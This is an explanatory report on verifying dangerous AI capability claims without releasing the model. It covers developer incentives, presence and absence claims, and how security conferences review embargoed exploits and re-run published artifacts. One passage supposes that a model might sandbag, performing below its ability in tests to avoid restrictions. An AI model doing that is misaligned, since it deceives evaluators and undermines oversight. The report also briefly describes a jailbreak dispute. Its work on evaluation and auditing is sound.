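# Verifying Dangerous AI Capability Claims Without Releasing the Model

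## What has to be verified, and why publication is the usual way

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it described as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company offered the model to selected organisations for defensive work and ruled out a general release for the time being (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Over 99% of the flaws found with the model were still unrepaired, so the company's researchers withheld the details of those too. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

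A developer may report that an unreleased model can do something dangerous, such as write attack software or break the cryptography that protects communications. The developer holds the model, the records of what it did and often whatever it produced. Governments, software maintainers and other researchers must still decide how far to believe the report, and sometimes how to act on it. Verifying the report means finding reasons to believe or disbelieve it that do not depend on the developer's word, without spreading the danger.

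### Basic terms

A language model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further without the developer's knowledge. Most outsiders can use a model only through an interface (an API), which lets them send requests to the servers that hold it and receive its answers without getting the weights. Anthropic's partners use Mythos Preview this way. Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and these may differ in ability.

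Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget and further tuning. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software that gives the model files, runs its code and returns the results.

An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do something it should not. People who find a flaw usually report it privately and observe an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy in which the software's maintainers can fix it. Anthropic's own limit is 90 plus 45 days from the date of its report. An artifact is anything a research result depends on: code, data, a model, an exploit, a proof or a log.

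### Capability claims and the four questions

A capability claim is a statement that a given model can, or cannot, do a given task under stated conditions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define capabilities as the tasks a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, goes further and treats a claim that leaves out the elicitation as a claim about one testing configuration. The claim "This model can write exploits" is too vague to check unless it also names the checkpoint, the tools, the budget for each attempt, the kind of flaw and the share of attempts that succeed.

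Four things can be in doubt about a claim of this sort, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Does the artifact work?
2. Did this model produce it?
3. How much human help and money did it take?
4. How often does the model succeed?

Suppose a developer announces that its unreleased model has written an exploit for a popular mail server. An outside tester installs the mail server on an isolated machine, runs the exploit and gains full control. This confirms that the exploit works, but not that the model wrote it, since one of the developer's engineers could have done so. The developer then shows the tester its logs, which confirm that the model wrote every line. But the model started from a description of the flaw that somebody had posted on a forum two years earlier, so it did not discover the flaw itself.

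The logs also show that an engineer spent two weeks building a scaffold for this one server. The successful attempt cost $60 in computing, but the developer made 500 attempts at that price and the other 499 failed, so the whole search cost $30,000 plus the engineer's wages. In general, if each attempt costs *c* and succeeds independently with probability *p*, the first success takes an average of 1/*p* attempts and costs an average of *c*/*p*. Here that gives $60 / 0.002 = $30,000, although a single success in 500 gives only a very rough estimate of *p*.

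Now suppose a second developer's model writes an equally good exploit from the server's source code alone, with no engineer, in 400 attempts out of 500. The expected cost of a success falls to $75. Both developers can truthfully announce that their model wrote a working exploit for the mail server, but only the second model would let a person without training or much money produce one. Conversely, an exploit that a model wrote unaided may fail on the tester's machine only because the tester installed a different version of the server, even though the model could adapt it in minutes.

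Real evaluations have the same problem, especially with what "this model" refers to. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a flaw-finding system around a small model of 1.2 billion parameters and tested it on a program with nine planted flaws. The full system found all nine. Without the hand-made components, the same model found none that they could confirm by crashing the program, and two by the looser standard of citing the right line of code. A report that gave only the first score would have credited the model with work done by the system's builders. This was one small model on one target, so the size of the gap will not carry over to stronger models, but the experiment shows how a tester can find out what each part contributes by removing it and rerunning the test.

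Costs and success rates are just as easy to misread. Carlini and colleagues warn of this, noting that the run behind one of their best finds cost under $50, but the thousand runs it was part of cost just under $20,000. They did not report how often the model raises false alarms. The security researchers Schneier and Lie called the published evidence a "highlight reel" for that reason in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). If a model reports a thousand flaws and most are imaginary, skilled people still have to find the real ones, and a list of the model's successes would not show how many reports were false.

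### Claims of presence and claims of absence

Some developers claim that a model can do a dangerous task. Others, usually when they want to release a model, claim that it cannot, or that its ability is below some threshold of concern.

A claim that a capability is present needs different proof from a claim that it is absent. The first asserts that at least one way of using the model leads to success, and the second that no way does, whatever the prompt, scaffold, budget or further training. One success therefore proves presence, provided that the artifact works and the model really produced it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound, since the model can do at least this much. The bound holds only for the task and conditions tested. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard set will probably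 do about as well on other questions from that set, but it may do better or worse on real tasks, which do not come from the set.

Failed tests cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, because each one rules out only one way of using the model. In a 2024 example given by Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Researchers on a project called Naptime then put the same model in a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when they allowed several attempts. A model may also sandbag, meaning that it performs below its ability in a test, perhaps to avoid restrictions. Repeating the same kind of test would then only produce more failures.

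If the worry is misuse by people, evaluators may not need to show that a capability is absent in this absolute sense. It may be enough for them to be better than any likely attacker at bringing out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, because evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training, or the means to train it for the dangerous task. But the advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights, and they judged that the evaluations of the time fell well short of the standard. They also doubt that the argument extends to a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had elicited.

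A developer can defend only the bounded claim that a particular team, with particular tools and a particular budget, failed in a given number of attempts. Statistics can help readers judge how reassuring those failures are, but only if the developer discloses the team, the tools, the budget and the number of attempts, and such disclosure is poor in practice. A typical absence claim is that outside testers found no help with weapons above a threshold. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) say that to assess such a claim, a reader would need the testing protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, and the scope of the tests. Developers almost never publish the protocol or the reasons. They call the pattern an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest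 to reproduce. This is a judgement that relies on published transparency scores, and nobody has tested it by trying to reproduce a sample of claims of each kind. It does fit developers' incentives, since they lose nothing by documenting a score on a harmless benchmark.

### Reproduction, replication and publication

Scientists distinguish two ways of checking a result. In a reproduction, other people obtain consistent results using the original authors' artifacts. In a replication, they answer the same question with data or methods they made independently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defined the terms in much the same way after finding that some fields used them in opposite senses. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) used the opposite definitions until 2020, when it swapped them to match the rest of science (*New Changes to Badging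 Terminology*, 2020). A computing paper with an ACM badge from before May 2020 may therefore use "replicated" for what is now called a reproduction.

Reproduction can expose a faulty program, a misreported number or a step missing from the description, but not a mistake in the study's design, because the same artifacts will repeat it. Replication can expose a design mistake, but it is more expensive. In the invented example of the mail server exploit, a tester who runs the developer's exploit, or re-runs the developer's scaffold on the same checkpoint, is reproducing the result, while a tester who sets the model new targets, using their own prompts and tools, is replicating it.

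Nobody outside the developer can copy an unreleased model, so even replicating a capability result requires the developer's consent. A chemist who doubts a result, by contrast, can buy the same reagents and repeat the experiment. Testing a different model helps little, because it can show that AI is able to do the task but not that this model did it.

Scientists normally publish their materials so that others can check the work without asking for consent. In the 1990s the geophysicist Jon Claerbout argued that researchers should routinely share data and code, because small mistakes in a program can lead to serious errors in the reported results. Publication also prevents authors from choosing who checks their work, which matters more when they have something to gain. Anyone with doubts and the right knowledge can check it, including rivals and strangers.

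An episode from October 2025 shows how well publication can work as a check. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found existing papers that solved them. "Open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. The post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised. Bloom could correct the claim because the list and the papers were public. If OpenAI had withheld the solutions as too dangerous to publish, he would have had nothing to compare with the papers.

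### What can go wrong either way

Publication is a bad way to verify a claim when the published material is itself dangerous. Attackers can immediately use a working exploit for an unpatched flaw, and published weights give the capability to everyone, including people who will try harder to elicit it than the evaluators did. Even the test materials can be sensitive, since good prompts for eliciting a dangerous ability also show people how to use it.

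Believing an unverified claim can do harm, as events in June 2026 suggest. A US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for all customers to comply. Riegler and colleagues report that Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards, that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The two sides had no agreed way to measure what the jailbreak added. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards. Wrongly dismissing a claim can do as much harm, because maintainers who mistake a true warning for advertising will leave their software unrepaired.

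Developers are poorly placed to settle such doubts alone, because they have reasons both to overstate and to understate what their models can do. The National Academies describe how competition for prestige and grants tempts scientists to overstate their results, and a company also has customers and investors to impress. But it has reason to understate a dangerous finding that would delay a release or bring in a regulator. Anthropic stressed how far its model had advanced in April and how little the disputed jailbreak added in June. Both statements may well be true, but each suited the company at the time, and outsiders could not fully check either.

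None of this requires bad faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grants that many safety-relevant details are rightly confidential, but finds that companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. It adds that outside assessments are currently only a partial remedy, because the developer can influence when they happen, what they cover and whether anyone publishes them. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from more demand for them, though the point about developers' influence is a criticism of their own field.

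There are options between full release and blind trust. Schneier and Lie ask for overall performance figures, independent audits and funded access for academic researchers, but they do not ask Anthropic to make the model widely available. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat secrecy and openness as the ends of a spectrum, with controlled access in between. With controlled access, named outsiders examine the model or artifact under set conditions, and the public learns what they examined and concluded. Their precedent is ACM's badge system for computer science papers, which already allows authors to show reviewers a proprietary artifact without releasing it.

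## How security conferences review artifacts, including exploits under embargo

Computer security researchers have used a form of controlled access for years. After a conference accepts a paper, the authors can submit its artifacts to a committee of volunteers, who try to run them and compare the results with the paper. Papers that pass receive badges. This process, called artifact evaluation, exists mainly to make research easier to reuse, but several conferences also use it to review exploits that the authors cannot yet publish.

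### Origins

Artifact evaluation began at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE in 2011, and the programming-language conference OOPSLA adopted it in 2013. According to Beyer and Winter (2025), the early committees wanted artifacts that were consistent with the paper, as complete as possible, well documented and easy to reuse. Security conferences still use these criteria almost word for word. The criteria suit authors who want to help their readers, but they do not test for dishonesty.

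ACM later published a policy that defined common terms for badges but left each research community to work out its own procedures, as Ferro and Kelly explain in *SIGIR Initiative to Implement ACM Artifact Review and Badging*. This helps explain why conferences that award badges with the same names have different rules on secret artifacts.

ACSAC and WiSec began reviewing artifacts in 2017, and USENIX Security followed in 2020. By its fourth round, USENIX Security had a review committee of 127 people, most of whom had nominated themselves, including doctoral students and other early-career researchers. The chairs reported in their message for USENIX Security (2023) that the committee wrote nearly 350 reviews and exchanged more than 2,750 comments.

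All the leading security conferences now evaluate artifacts. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, used an automated tool to look for links to artifacts in nearly 9,000 papers published by four of these conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily over the period. It did not consistently rise when a conference changed its policy, although authors did move their files to more stable archives.

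### One artifact at USENIX Security '26

Suppose a university team builds a tool that searches mail servers for flaws, and uses it to write an exploit for a flaw that the maintainers have not yet fixed. The team submits a paper by the 5 February 2026 deadline.

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) requires each paper to include an appendix that lists every artifact reviewers need and explains how to access it. A team that withholds an exploit puts its tool and test data in an anonymous online folder and explains why the exploit is missing. It must also state whom it has told about the flaw. USENIX expects researchers to report flaws as soon as they discover them, and it may reject a paper if they waited without a convincing reason. The paper's reviewers also judge the reason for withholding the exploit. If they disagree with it, the team must submit the exploit or the paper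 will not be accepted.

On 14 May the team learns that USENIX Security has conditionally accepted its paper. It then has one week to place the tool and data in a permanent public archive such as Zenodo. GitHub does not count. The artifact committee checks that everything the authors promised is public, matches what they submitted in February and covers the paper's main contributions. The committee's decision comes on 9 June, two days before the final paper is due. Under USENIX Security's *Submission instructions*, a team that fails this check or misses the deadline loses its acceptance.

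The rest is optional. By 18 June the team may ask the committee to test whether the tool works and whether it reproduces the published results. The team writes a short guide to the hardware and software needed, the paper's major claims and the steps for reproducing each one. At least two committee members then examine the artifact. The review is single-blind, so the reviewers know who the authors are but stay anonymous themselves. Reviewers and authors exchange messages through the submission website from 26 June to 22 July, and the authors can fix whatever does not work. The committee announces its decisions on 29 July, and the conference opens on 12 August.

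Authors do not choose their artifact's reviewers, whereas an AI developer usually chooses its outside testers. At ACSAC, for example, the chairs assign artifacts after reviewers state their preferences and declare conflicts of interest (ACSAC's *Artifact Evaluation Reviewer Guide*). Reviewers' anonymity is harder to protect when the artifact stays on the authors' computers. ACSAC tells reviewers in such cases not to reveal their institution's network address, and IEEE S&P's *Artifact Evaluation Process* tells authors not to put tracking tools on their artifact websites. An AI developer could likewise monitor reviewers who use a model through its API, because every request passes through its servers.

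### The three badges

USENIX Security's *Badges* requires files to be in a permanent public archive to earn the Artifacts Available badge. For this badge, the committee does not check whether the files work, are correct or come with instructions.

For the **Artifacts Functional** badge, reviewers check that the artifact runs, has adequate documentation and includes the key components described in the paper. They do not need to reproduce the paper's results. PoPETs, the journal of the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS), lets authors with a proprietary model substitute a dummy that may perform worse, so that reviewers can test the software around it. That is reasonable for a paper about the software, but reviewers could not use a dummy to check a claim about what the real model can do.

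For **Results Reproduced**, reviewers must use the artifact to obtain results that support the paper's main claims. The numbers need not match exactly, and PoPETs suggests a 5% margin as a rule of thumb. ACM also has a badge for replication, but USENIX Security does not.

A paper with all three badges may still be wrong. Artifact reviewers do not have to judge its scientific soundness, because other people have already accepted the paper. The *Evaluator guide* on secartifacts, the website where security conferences post their artifact rules and results, asks reviewers only to tell the chairs if they happen to notice a technical flaw. *The goals of artifact evaluation*, a researcher's critique on neuromancer.sk, argues that reviewers have too little time to have much chance of finding a bug or data error that invalidates the results, and even less chance of catching an author who has faked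 them.

A Reproduced badge on an exploit would show only that the exploit works. To check whether a model wrote it, how much help the model had and how reliably it can succeed, reviewers would also need the model, the scaffold and the logs, and enough time to use them. IEEE S&P asks that experiments take no more than one day and lets authors submit smaller versions of longer experiments, but a smaller version can miss rare successes. If a model succeeds once in 500 attempts, a test of 50 attempts will produce no success about 90% of the time (0.998^50 ≈ 0.90), even though the capability claim is true.

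Artifact reviewers at USENIX Security and IEEE S&P evaluate proofs that a computer can check, but they lack the time and often the expertise to evaluate proofs on paper. A developer who claims a model has found a mathematical weakness in a cipher would therefore need to supply a machine-checkable proof or a program that demonstrates the weakness.

### What authors may keep secret

USENIX gives zero-day exploits, which use flaws that have no fix yet, as an example of artifacts that authors may have ethical reasons to withhold. It says this applies only "in some cases", so authors still have to justify withholding an exploit. They can also argue that attackers would use a method before defences against it were in place.

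The exception covers only the dangerous part. The team with the mail server exploit must still publish its search tool and test data, unless it can show these are dangerous too. If it restricts access to harmless files, during the review or afterwards, USENIX withdraws the paper's acceptance. The suggested solution is two deposits, one public and one restricted.

For the restricted deposit, USENIX recommends a Zenodo feature that stores files permanently but requires people to request access. This preserves the exploit for later examination but lets the authors decide who examines it. For that reason, PoPETs refuses to give its Available badge to such deposits. USENIX defines its own Available badge in terms of public files and does not explain how a restricted deposit affects it.

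The committee can also review the exploit itself. USENIX lists "exploits under embargo" among the artifacts that authors may submit, along with models and proprietary programs. Reviewers must keep all submitted material confidential during and after the evaluation, and may not retain any of it. Authors who cannot publish an artifact may still apply for the Functional and Reproduced badges. An exploit could therefore stay secret and still receive a public badge confirming that it works, which is close to what a developer with a dangerous capability claim needs.

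Authors must flag any artifact that is destructive by design so that reviewers can take precautions before running it. They can also ask USENIX to withhold the paper until the conference opens, but no later. This only affects papers from the earlier round, which have final versions due on 15 January and would otherwise go online months before the conference. Papers from the February deadline all appear on opening day anyway.

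Many embargoes will end before the committee starts work. If the team reported its flaw on 5 February and followed Anthropic's limit of 90 plus 45 days, it could publish the details from 20 June, six days before the discussion with reviewers begins. Confidential review matters most for flaws that take longer than 135 days to fix or that authors discover late.

### How safe the secrets are

Confidentiality depends largely on the reviewers' good behaviour. ACSAC says it trusts them to delete artifacts after the evaluation, which nobody can easily check. It lets reviewers use AI tools to get an artifact running, but warns them not to disclose sensitive material in the process, such as unreported bugs in widely used software. Pasting an embargoed exploit into a commercial chatbot would send it to another company.

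The submission website is another weak point. On 16 January 2026 an attacker broke into HotCRP.com, which many conferences use to handle papers, and downloaded the documents of about 500 submissions to the security conference CCS 2026. In *Security notice 202601*, Kohler (2026) reported no evidence of bulk downloads from other conferences. Two outside researchers reported a separate critical flaw in the software the same day, and Kohler fixed both flaws.

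The stolen files were papers and their attachments, not artifacts under review, but USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACSAC and PoPETs also use HotCRP for artifact evaluation. USENIX Security asks authors to put the access key in their submission when they give reviewers remote access to special hardware. A committee handling an exploit for a major operating system, or access to an unreleased AI model, would attract much more capable attackers than one handling ordinary research code.

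### Other conferences

USENIX also runs two specialised conferences, WOOT on attack research and VehicleSec on vehicle security. Under the *WOOT '26 Call for Artifacts*, evaluation is optional, one reviewer is enough, and authors need not publish anything unless they want the Available badge. The *VehicleSec '26 Preliminary Call for Artifacts* also makes evaluation optional, but while a paper is undergoing final revisions, its reviewers may demand the artifact to verify the claims, and they can reject the paper if the authors refuse without a good reason.

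NDSS, another large security conference, also leaves the choice to authors. Its artifact review starts with about a week of preliminary questions, when reviewers can check whether an artifact runs at all.

The conferences disagree about whether an artifact can earn the Functional or Reproduced badge without becoming public:

| Conference | Badge without public release? |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Yes, if reviewers accept the reason for secrecy |
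| USENIX VehicleSec | Yes |
| USENIX WOOT | Yes |
| NDSS | Yes |
| PoPETs | Only if release could endanger someone |
| IEEE S&P | Only if release will follow later |
| ACSAC | No |

In its call for artifacts, IEEE S&P offers to delay the release of exploits under embargo but refuses to evaluate proprietary artifacts that will never become public. However, its detailed instructions allow authors to include proprietary models, data and code if they identify what will stay private, and the committee may refuse a badge if the public part is not meaningful by itself. Under either document, a developer that never intended to release any meaningful part of its artifact could not expect a badge.

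ACSAC is stricter still because its badges are cumulative. An artifact must qualify as Available before it can qualify as Functional, and a promise to publish later is not enough for the final award. Reviewers may receive embargoed exploits, according to ACSAC's guide, but under these rules an exploit still secret at the final deadline could not earn a badge.

ACM's policy is more permissive. EAPLS (2021), a European programming-language association whose badges follow ACM's, requires authors to show evaluated artifacts to reviewers but not to the public. sysartifacts, a similar site for computer systems conferences, calls the check for the Functional badge an "independent audit". In its reviewing instructions, cTuning asks authors whose artifacts depend on proprietary components to explain how to obtain those components, and to supply substitutes for proprietary data. A substitute dataset,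 like a dummy model, lets reviewers test the analysis but not the original result.

### Badge counts in 2026

NDSS evaluated 114 artifacts for its 2026 conference. It judged 112 Available, 97 Functional and 70 Reproduced, according to secartifacts' *Results*. The site's *Results* for IEEE S&P list 56 Available badges, 46 Functional and 37 Reproduced, though one paper appears twice. Many of these papers describe attacks. One on hijacking Bluetooth accessories through Google's Fast Pair protocol earned all three badges, as did one on corrupting data in modern memory chips. Committees can evidently run attack code, at least when authors are willing to publish it.

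These figures do not measure how much security research works. Authors chose whether to submit artifacts, and those who expected to fail had little reason to take part. Reviewers also help authors fix problems, and under the evaluator guide an artifact should miss a badge only if time ran out or the authors were unresponsive or unreasonable. The 61% Reproduced rate at NDSS is therefore the rate among authors who volunteered and had help. At USENIX Security 2023, where the chairs published the total number of papers, 96 of 442 papers (22%) earned the Reproduced badge. The rate was this low mostly because the other authors never submitted an artifact or did not reach that stage.

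The compulsory check at USENIX Security '26 has changed how many papers earn the Available badge, but not how many earn the other badges. In June 2026, the conference's *Results* on secartifacts showed most papers with only the Available badge.

Two of the NDSS artifacts earned badges but not the Available badge. FirmCross, a tool for finding flaws in the software of internet-connected devices, earned Functional and Reproduced, and a paper on fooling image recognition with near-infrared light earned Functional. The list gives no reasons, so an embargo may not have been involved, but both cases show that a committee will award badges to artifacts the public cannot obtain.

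There appears to be no published account of how a committee handled an embargoed exploit. The USENIX Security chairs did not mention one in their 2023 report. WOOT's chairs write that exploits may bring "additional hurdles" and that they still need experience of how best to deal with them. WOOT specialises in attacks, so its chairs would be among the first to have that experience. Conferences have agreed to review secret exploits, but outsiders cannot tell how often they have reviewed one, what precautions the reviewers took or whether anything leaked.

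### Security risks that reviewers do not look for

Committees check whether an artifact works, but not whether it is safe for other people to use. *On the Security of Research Artifacts* (Rani and Rossow, 2026) examined 509 artifacts from USENIX Security 2025 and NDSS 2025 for weaknesses that could harm anyone who ran or reused them. Automated scanners produced 325,338 warnings. The researchers inspected 250 of these by hand, five from each of the 50 most widespread types, and judged 104 (41.6%) to be relevant to security and the rest to be false alarms.

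That percentage overstates the problem. In a later version of the paper, which covers four conferences over three years, Rani and Rossow inspected a new sample of 250 warnings and found 112 relevant to security. Of those, they judged that an outsider could plausibly exploit the weakness in only ten when somebody reused the artifact. The other 102 were unsafe habits worth correcting. The sample contains equal numbers of each common type of warning, so ten in 250 is not an estimate of the share of all warnings, or of all artifacts, that are dangerous.

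They also tested whether AI could do the sorting. The best system, built on Claude Sonnet 5, correctly separated relevant warnings from false alarms in 94.4% of cases, but it recognised only four of the ten serious ones. A version built on GPT-5.6 found nine of the ten but also raised about six false alarms. A committee could use such a tool to decide where to look first, but people would still need to check the results.

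Rani and Rossow propose an optional security badge and a checklist for authors and reviewers. The checklist covers untrusted input, unsafe operations, vulnerable third-party code and the setting in which the artifact is meant to run. These items all concern accidental weaknesses, so an exploit that worked as intended could pass every one. The authors and the paper's reviewers would still have to decide whether to publish it.

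## How often published security research can be re-run

Artifact committees test new artifacts while the authors are available to fix problems. In three recent studies, other researchers tried to run published security artifacts months or years later without that help, and fewer than half of the artifacts worked. Many failures had mundane causes, such as a missing file or an outdated software library, so they are weak evidence about whether the published results are true.

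### Three studies

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues looked for every paper that used machine learning at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022, and found 744 (*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, 2023). Their second study, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (2025), covered 2,009 papers on all topics at ACSAC, WiSec, AsiaCCS and EuroS&P between 2013 and 2023.

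Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, studied a more promising sample of 97 artifacts from PETS and ACSAC. All of them already held the top badge, which means a committee had once used each one to obtain the published results. Ballon (2026) reports in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* that the team did not contact the artifacts' authors but used web searches and AI tools when something broke.

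| | Olszewski and colleagues, 2023 | Olszewski and colleagues, 2025 | Mirkovic and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 744 papers | 2,009 papers | 97 badged artifacts |
| Artifacts found | 298 | 579 | 85 complete |
| Time for set-up and repairs | 1 hour | 1 hour | About 1 hour |
| Time for training or other slow jobs | 10 hours | 10 hours | None stated |
| Artifacts that ran | 44% of 298 | 35% of 579 | 44% of 97 |
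| Strictest measure of success | 59 gave results within 5% of the paper's | 78 ran and were made to regenerate the paper's results | 23 took under ten minutes of active work |

Most of the papers in the first two studies could not be re-run because they came with no code. Of the 298 artifacts in the 2023 study, 56% never ran. Another 18% ran but lacked inputs or outputs the team needed to check the results, 4% gave different results, and 20% gave the same results. The 59 successes are 8% of all 744 papers.

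The 2025 study's abstract says that only 3.9% of papers "produce a reproducible artifact". This is the share of papers (78 of 2,009) whose artifact ran and was built to regenerate the published results, not the share whose results hold up. Other artifacts ran but were tools or demonstrations with no experiment to repeat. The figure is also an average over eleven years of rapid change. Between 2013 and 2023, the share of papers with code rose from 3% to 50%, and the share with code that the team could run rose from under 1% to 21%.

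Even the badged artifacts often did not run. Twelve of the 97 had disappeared or lacked essential parts, 23 needed hardware or software that is not widely available, and 19 did not run within the hour. Three artifacts that had worked during evaluation were unusable four months later. For the 43 that did run, the team did not check whether the papers' claims were valid.

### Causes of failure

**Software versions.** Research code depends on outside software libraries that keep changing. The most common problem in the 2023 study was that authors had not recorded which versions they used, and their code no longer worked with the current ones. Some artifacts from 2022 still relied on an abandoned version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. A container, which packages a program with all the software it needs, usually prevents these problems, although the 2025 team found several that did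 not build.

Some artifacts lacked files that their code needed, or included raw data but no labels. One had more than 70 files, no instructions, and a disabled main program. Another printed "DONE!" and produced no other output. In the 2025 study, 78 of the 167 artifacts with complete instructions ran (47%), compared with 20% of those with an empty instruction file.

The 2025 study found 56 broken links to code, more than half of them in papers from the previous four years. One artifact had an availability badge, but its link led to an empty GitHub page. USENIX Security requires files to be in a permanent archive, which should prevent this.

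In the 2025 study, 11% of artifacts needed equipment or a licence that the team did not have. One artifact in the 2023 study came without its data, and collecting it again required a $1,000 oscilloscope. An unreleased AI model is an extreme case of this problem.

Results can depend on settings that the paper does not mention. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) documented this in *SoK* for fuzzing, which finds software flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. They surveyed 150 fuzzing papers and tried to reproduce claims from eight of them. By default, they ran each tool ten times for 24 hours.

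One of the eight papers presented MemLock, a tool that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. Its authors had lowered a memory limit on one test program, which made such crashes easier to cause. This change appeared in the artifact but not in the paper, and without it the tool did not find the claimed crashes. In another case, a tool called PolyFuzz appeared to have started with 58 example files for one program, while its rival had 39. Before testing began, PolyFuzz's files exercised more than three times as much of the program as its rival's. The authors said they had used the same files for every tool, but they had not kept them, so nobody could check.

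In a test of a language model, the prompts, scaffold and budget are settings of this kind.

Fuzzers choose their inputs partly at random, so two runs of the same tool can find different flaws. Yet in 55% of the surveyed papers, at least one experiment had fewer than ten runs, and 63% of the papers included no statistical test.

With only a few runs, luck can make one fuzzer look better than another. Suppose researchers run a new fuzzer and an old one three times each, and every score from the new one is higher than every score from the old one. If the two tools were equally good, the six rankings could be divided between them in 20 equally likely ways, and in two of these one tool would have the top three scores. Luck alone would therefore produce such a clean split 10% of the time, which is too often to meet the usual 5% standard. With ten runs each, the chance falls to about 1 in 92,000.

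The award-winning paper on DARWIN, a fuzzer, reported that the tool covered the most code on 15 of 19 test programs. When Schloegel and colleagues repeated the comparison, DARWIN covered the most code on nine of 18 programs, and only four of those leads were statistically significant.

**Hosted models.** Researchers who study a language model through an API depend on a company to keep serving the same model. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, inspected 640 papers that applied language models to programming tasks, and the papers' artifacts, but did not re-run the experiments. About 36% of the papers had access or licensing problems, such as dependence on a proprietary API, and 32% did not identify the exact version of a model, dataset or software library. If authors name only the "latest" version of a hosted model, later researchers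 will test whatever the company is serving at the time.

Companies can also withdraw a model. While Anthropic had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off in June 2026, customers could not repeat experiments on either. Capability claims about an unreleased model are even harder to re-test, because outsiders can re-run a test only if the developer has kept the exact checkpoint and scaffold it used.

### What an hour's limit does to the numbers

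Time limits make large studies feasible. An early example, the University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science*, looked for the code behind 601 computer systems papers and tested only whether it would build. According to Olszewski and colleagues, 32% of the papers considered had code that compiled within 30 minutes. Their own studies also ran the code, and the 2023 study took eight person-years even with the one-hour limit.

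Finding out whether something can be reproduced at all may take much longer than an hour. Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the reproducibility of crowd-reported security vulnerabilities*, had a group of analysts try to reproduce 368 publicly reported software flaws. The analysts spent 3,600 hours on it, or nearly ten hours per flaw, though reproducing a flaw from a written report is a different task from running finished code.

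In the 2023 study, the team stopped training each model after ten hours and tested it, although some models needed months of training according to their original instructions. Such a model could fall short of its published score only because its training was incomplete.

Other rules made the results look better. Olszewski and colleagues recorded the most favourable outcome for each artifact in both studies, and in the 2025 study they counted an artifact as a success even if it reproduced only some of a paper's results.

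The percentages therefore show how far a competent stranger gets in about an hour. They are a poor guide to how many artifacts a committee could get running in several weeks with the authors' help. For example, committees had reproduced results with all 97 badged artifacts, but Mirkovic and colleagues could run only 43. Their study cannot separate the effects of the time limit, the lack of contact with authors and the age of the artifacts.

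### What failed and successful re-runs prove

A result may still be true even if its artifact does not run. Broken links and outdated libraries affect both sound and unsound research, so a failure to run is only weak evidence that a result is unsound. Suppose artifacts fail to run for 50% of sound results and 60% of unsound ones. A failure then multiplies the odds that a result is unsound by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so a reader who had put the chance at 20% should raise it only to 23%.

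The 2023 study supports this reading. The team could compare figures from about 70 artifacts with those in the papers, and 59 artifacts matched. Authors who publish working code may be more careful than others, so the same rate might not hold for the artifacts that failed. Still, the team rarely got a different result, and usually could not get one at all.

A re-run that works but gives a different answer is much stronger evidence against a claim. The paper on FuzzJIT, a tool for testing web browsers, reported that it covered between 16% and 33% more code than its main rival. Schloegel and colleagues found that it covered between 2% and 12% less. They suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of the rival, but FuzzJIT's developers did not reply to their questions. Schloegel and colleagues chose their eight papers because something in the evaluations had caught their attention,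 so their failure to fully reproduce the claims does not show how often fuzzing research in general fails to reproduce.

Olszewski and colleagues note that a successful re-run can also repeat the authors' mistake. For example, the authors behind FishFuzz, another of the eight tools, measured every tool with a version of the test program that contained extra checking code, and only FishFuzz had saved inputs for exercising that code. Measured this way, FishFuzz covered 8.44% more of one program than its rival, and a re-run would have confirmed that number. With a neutral version of the program, the lead fell to 1.69%.

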